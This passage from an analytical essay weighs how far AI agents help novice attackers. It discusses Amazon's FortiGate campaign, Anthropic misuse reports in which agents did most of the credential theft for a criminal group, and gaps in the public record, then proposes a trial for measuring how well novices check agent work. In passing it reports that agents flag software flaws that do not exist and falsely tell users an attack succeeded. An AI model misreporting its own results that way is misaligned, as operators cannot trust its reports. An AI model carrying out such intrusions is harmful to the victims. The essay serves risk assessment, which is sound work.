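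The campaign closely resembles the case of a novice with many possible targets. The attacker could tell whether each attempt had worked and lost little by failing, because there was always another firewall to try. An attacker in this position can succeed hundreds of times with a method that nearly always fails. Amazon doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried. Getting into 600 devices would mean a success rate of about one in ten if the attacker tried 6,000 firewalls, or about one in a thousand if the attacker tried 600,000.

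The attacker also left their plans, stolen login details and information about victims unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach, apparently without realizing it. This is how Amazon learned so much about them. Someone who didn't know how to secure a server would have seen nothing wrong, and successful break-ins would not have revealed the mistake, even though it could lead to the attacker's arrest.

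It is less clear that this attacker was a novice. The TechCentral.ie headline *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* uses that word, but Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and says they could run standard hacking tools, which the shop owner couldn't do. Amazon describes an AI that wrote programs, plans and commands, which the attacker seems to have then used. It doesn't describe an agent that carried out the whole operation. An agent that ran the commands itself, read the errors and changed its approach might have got past some of the obstacles that stopped this attacker, as Claude Code did on RAND's challenges.

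### Cases from later in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, attackers stole access credentials belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

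Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. It reports that a lone political activist, separate groups of criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against several victims. The company says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

The cases better support the narrower claim that a few people can now do what used to take a larger team, but those few can still be skilled. Anthropic describes some of the criminals as advanced. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two undergraduates at a Chinese university whose agents produced more than a dozen possible discoveries of unknown software flaws in a month. Running such a project suggests considerable knowledge, even for students. Agents also report flaws that don't exist, so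 someone has to find out which of these are real.

People still reviewed the results in these campaigns, and a lack of skill would probably hurt most at that step. But the review could be easier than in a migration. A thief who steals a customer database can see names and card numbers in it, and doesn't need to know whether every record is there. The shop owner needs to know that about her own database because she runs her business on it. The thief can therefore tolerate errors that would ruin the migration, so an unreliable agent may be much more useful to a thief than to her.

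All five biology cases in the same report involved scientists with links to states, not novices, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026). That fits the expectation that unreliable help is most useful to people who can judge it, at least where the work is physical and mistakes have serious consequences. But five cases are very few, and novices who tried and failed would have been less likely to appear in a report about the most notable misuse.

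### Failures that leave no record

Published cases are a poor guide to how often novices succeed, because they don't show how many tried. Suppose ten unskilled people each use agents to carry out a serious attack, and investigators find five of them and publish what they learn. The success rate would be 1% if 1,000 people had tried and 50% if 20 had, but the published cases could look the same.

Records of attacks may miss silent failures. When an agent falsely tells a novice that an attack worked, there may be no victim to report it and nothing for an investigator to find. The model's developer could still see the attempt in its records, but it might not know whether the agent's claims were true either. Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse.

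The record can also leave out successful attacks that used AI. Amazon learned about the FortiGate campaign because the attacker left the evidence in the open. An attacker who hid the evidence better, or whose agent did, might have succeeded just as often without anyone connecting the break-ins to AI. Developers can't see how people use models on their own computers, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude.

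Investigators also have to infer how skilled an attacker is, and AI makes this much harder. Amazon relied partly on the style of the attacker's programs, which looked like unrefined AI-written code. But a skilled person in a hurry could leave code in that state, and an unskilled one could ask the AI to tidy it. The attacker's repeated failures are better evidence, since someone more skilled would presumably have overcome some of them.

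Counting an attacker's techniques isn't enough to judge their skill either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The share of actors Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

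The narrow gap between 16 and 20 techniques could mean that AI has brought novices close to experts, or that the number of techniques was never a good measure of what someone can achieve. Anthropic gave the GTG-1002 operation its highest possible risk score, yet many medium-risk actors used a similar number of techniques. The count also includes techniques that attackers tried without success. The analysis covers only the 832 accounts with enough detail, so it may leave out people who tried briefly and gave up.

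The trials avoid most of these problems because the researchers knew how many people took part, what experience they had and who failed. But three of the four main studies used models from 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since the ones in RAND's second study. The trials with a sound comparison group therefore tested AI that people no longer have reason to use, while the evidence about current agents comes from demonstrations and selected cases. An assessor would probably underestimate what a novice can do today by relying only on the trials, and could easily overestimate it by relying only on the cases.

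### A trial that would isolate checking

Better evidence would come from a trial designed around the operator's ability to check. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks under four arrangements:

- The agent works alone from a single written instruction.
- A novice directs the agent and decides what to accept.
- A novice directs the agent and learns truthfully after each stage whether it worked.
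- An expert directs the agent.

Comparing the two groups of novices would show how much being unable to check the work harms the results, and comparing the informed novices with the experts would show what expertise adds once everyone knows which stages have failed. If the ordinary novices did no better than the agent alone, their supervision would add nothing. They could also do worse than the agent alone, by interrupting a run that was going well or asking for changes that break something.

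The earlier example of a ten-stage migration shows what the results might look like. The agent again gets each stage right 90% of the time. The ordinary novices notice none of the failures, the informed novices repeat each failed stage once, and the experts catch and fix 90% of the bad stages:

| Arrangement | If repeated attempts are independent | If half of the failures would happen every time |
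|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 35% | 35% |
| Novice | 35% | 35% |
| Novice who knows which stages failed | 90% | 58% |
| Expert | 90% | 90% |

In the first case, a reliable test would give a novice everything an expert provides. In the second, the test would help a good deal, but some stages would still need someone who could see what the agent was doing wrong. Hong and colleagues' experience with the DNA task suggests that the second case may be common, at least in laboratory work. Real novices would also notice some failures unaided, so the ordinary group should do somewhat better than 35%.

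The informed novices should be told only whether a stage worked. Telling them that one year of orders is missing would also give them part of an expert's diagnosis. The researchers should also give the agent the same yes-or-no answers with no person involved. If the agent did as well as the informed novices, an automatic test would be enough to remove the limit, and the novice's judgement would hardly matter.

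All the novices should record whether they think each stage worked, and how sure they are, before anyone tells them the result. This would directly measure how many failures people without expertise don't notice. Independent graders would need to inspect the finished system rather than rely on the agent's closing message, and they should also record the result of each stage. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along a procedure, and Hong and colleagues found effects at intermediate steps that their final figures didn't show.

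Researchers could study all of this with safe tasks, such as moving a shop's records or setting up a secure website, which can fail visibly or silently. They could publish the results without helping anyone do harm. To test how much retries depend on mistakes being easy to undo, they could give half of the participants an untouched copy of the original data and the others no backup. A separate trial with active defenders could then test how well the findings apply to attacks. To measure uplift as well, they would need another group of novices who work without AI.

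The trial should use the same agent throughout. Hong and colleagues gave their participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 nearly three-quarters of the way through. This made their trial more realistic but made it less clear what it was measuring. Results from a fixed agent will go out of date sooner, so the trial should be short enough to repeat. The versions without a person could run again within days of a new model's release.

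Task difficulty needs the most care because it affects how many people the researchers must recruit. With success rates of 35% and 58%, about 100 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the tasks were so hard that only 5% of one group and 10% of the other succeeded, they would need about 580 in each. Hong and colleagues ran into this problem when their tasks proved much harder than they had expected. Researchers could avoid it at little expense by piloting the tasks with the agent alone and adjusting them until it succeeded about a third of the time, before recruiting anyone.
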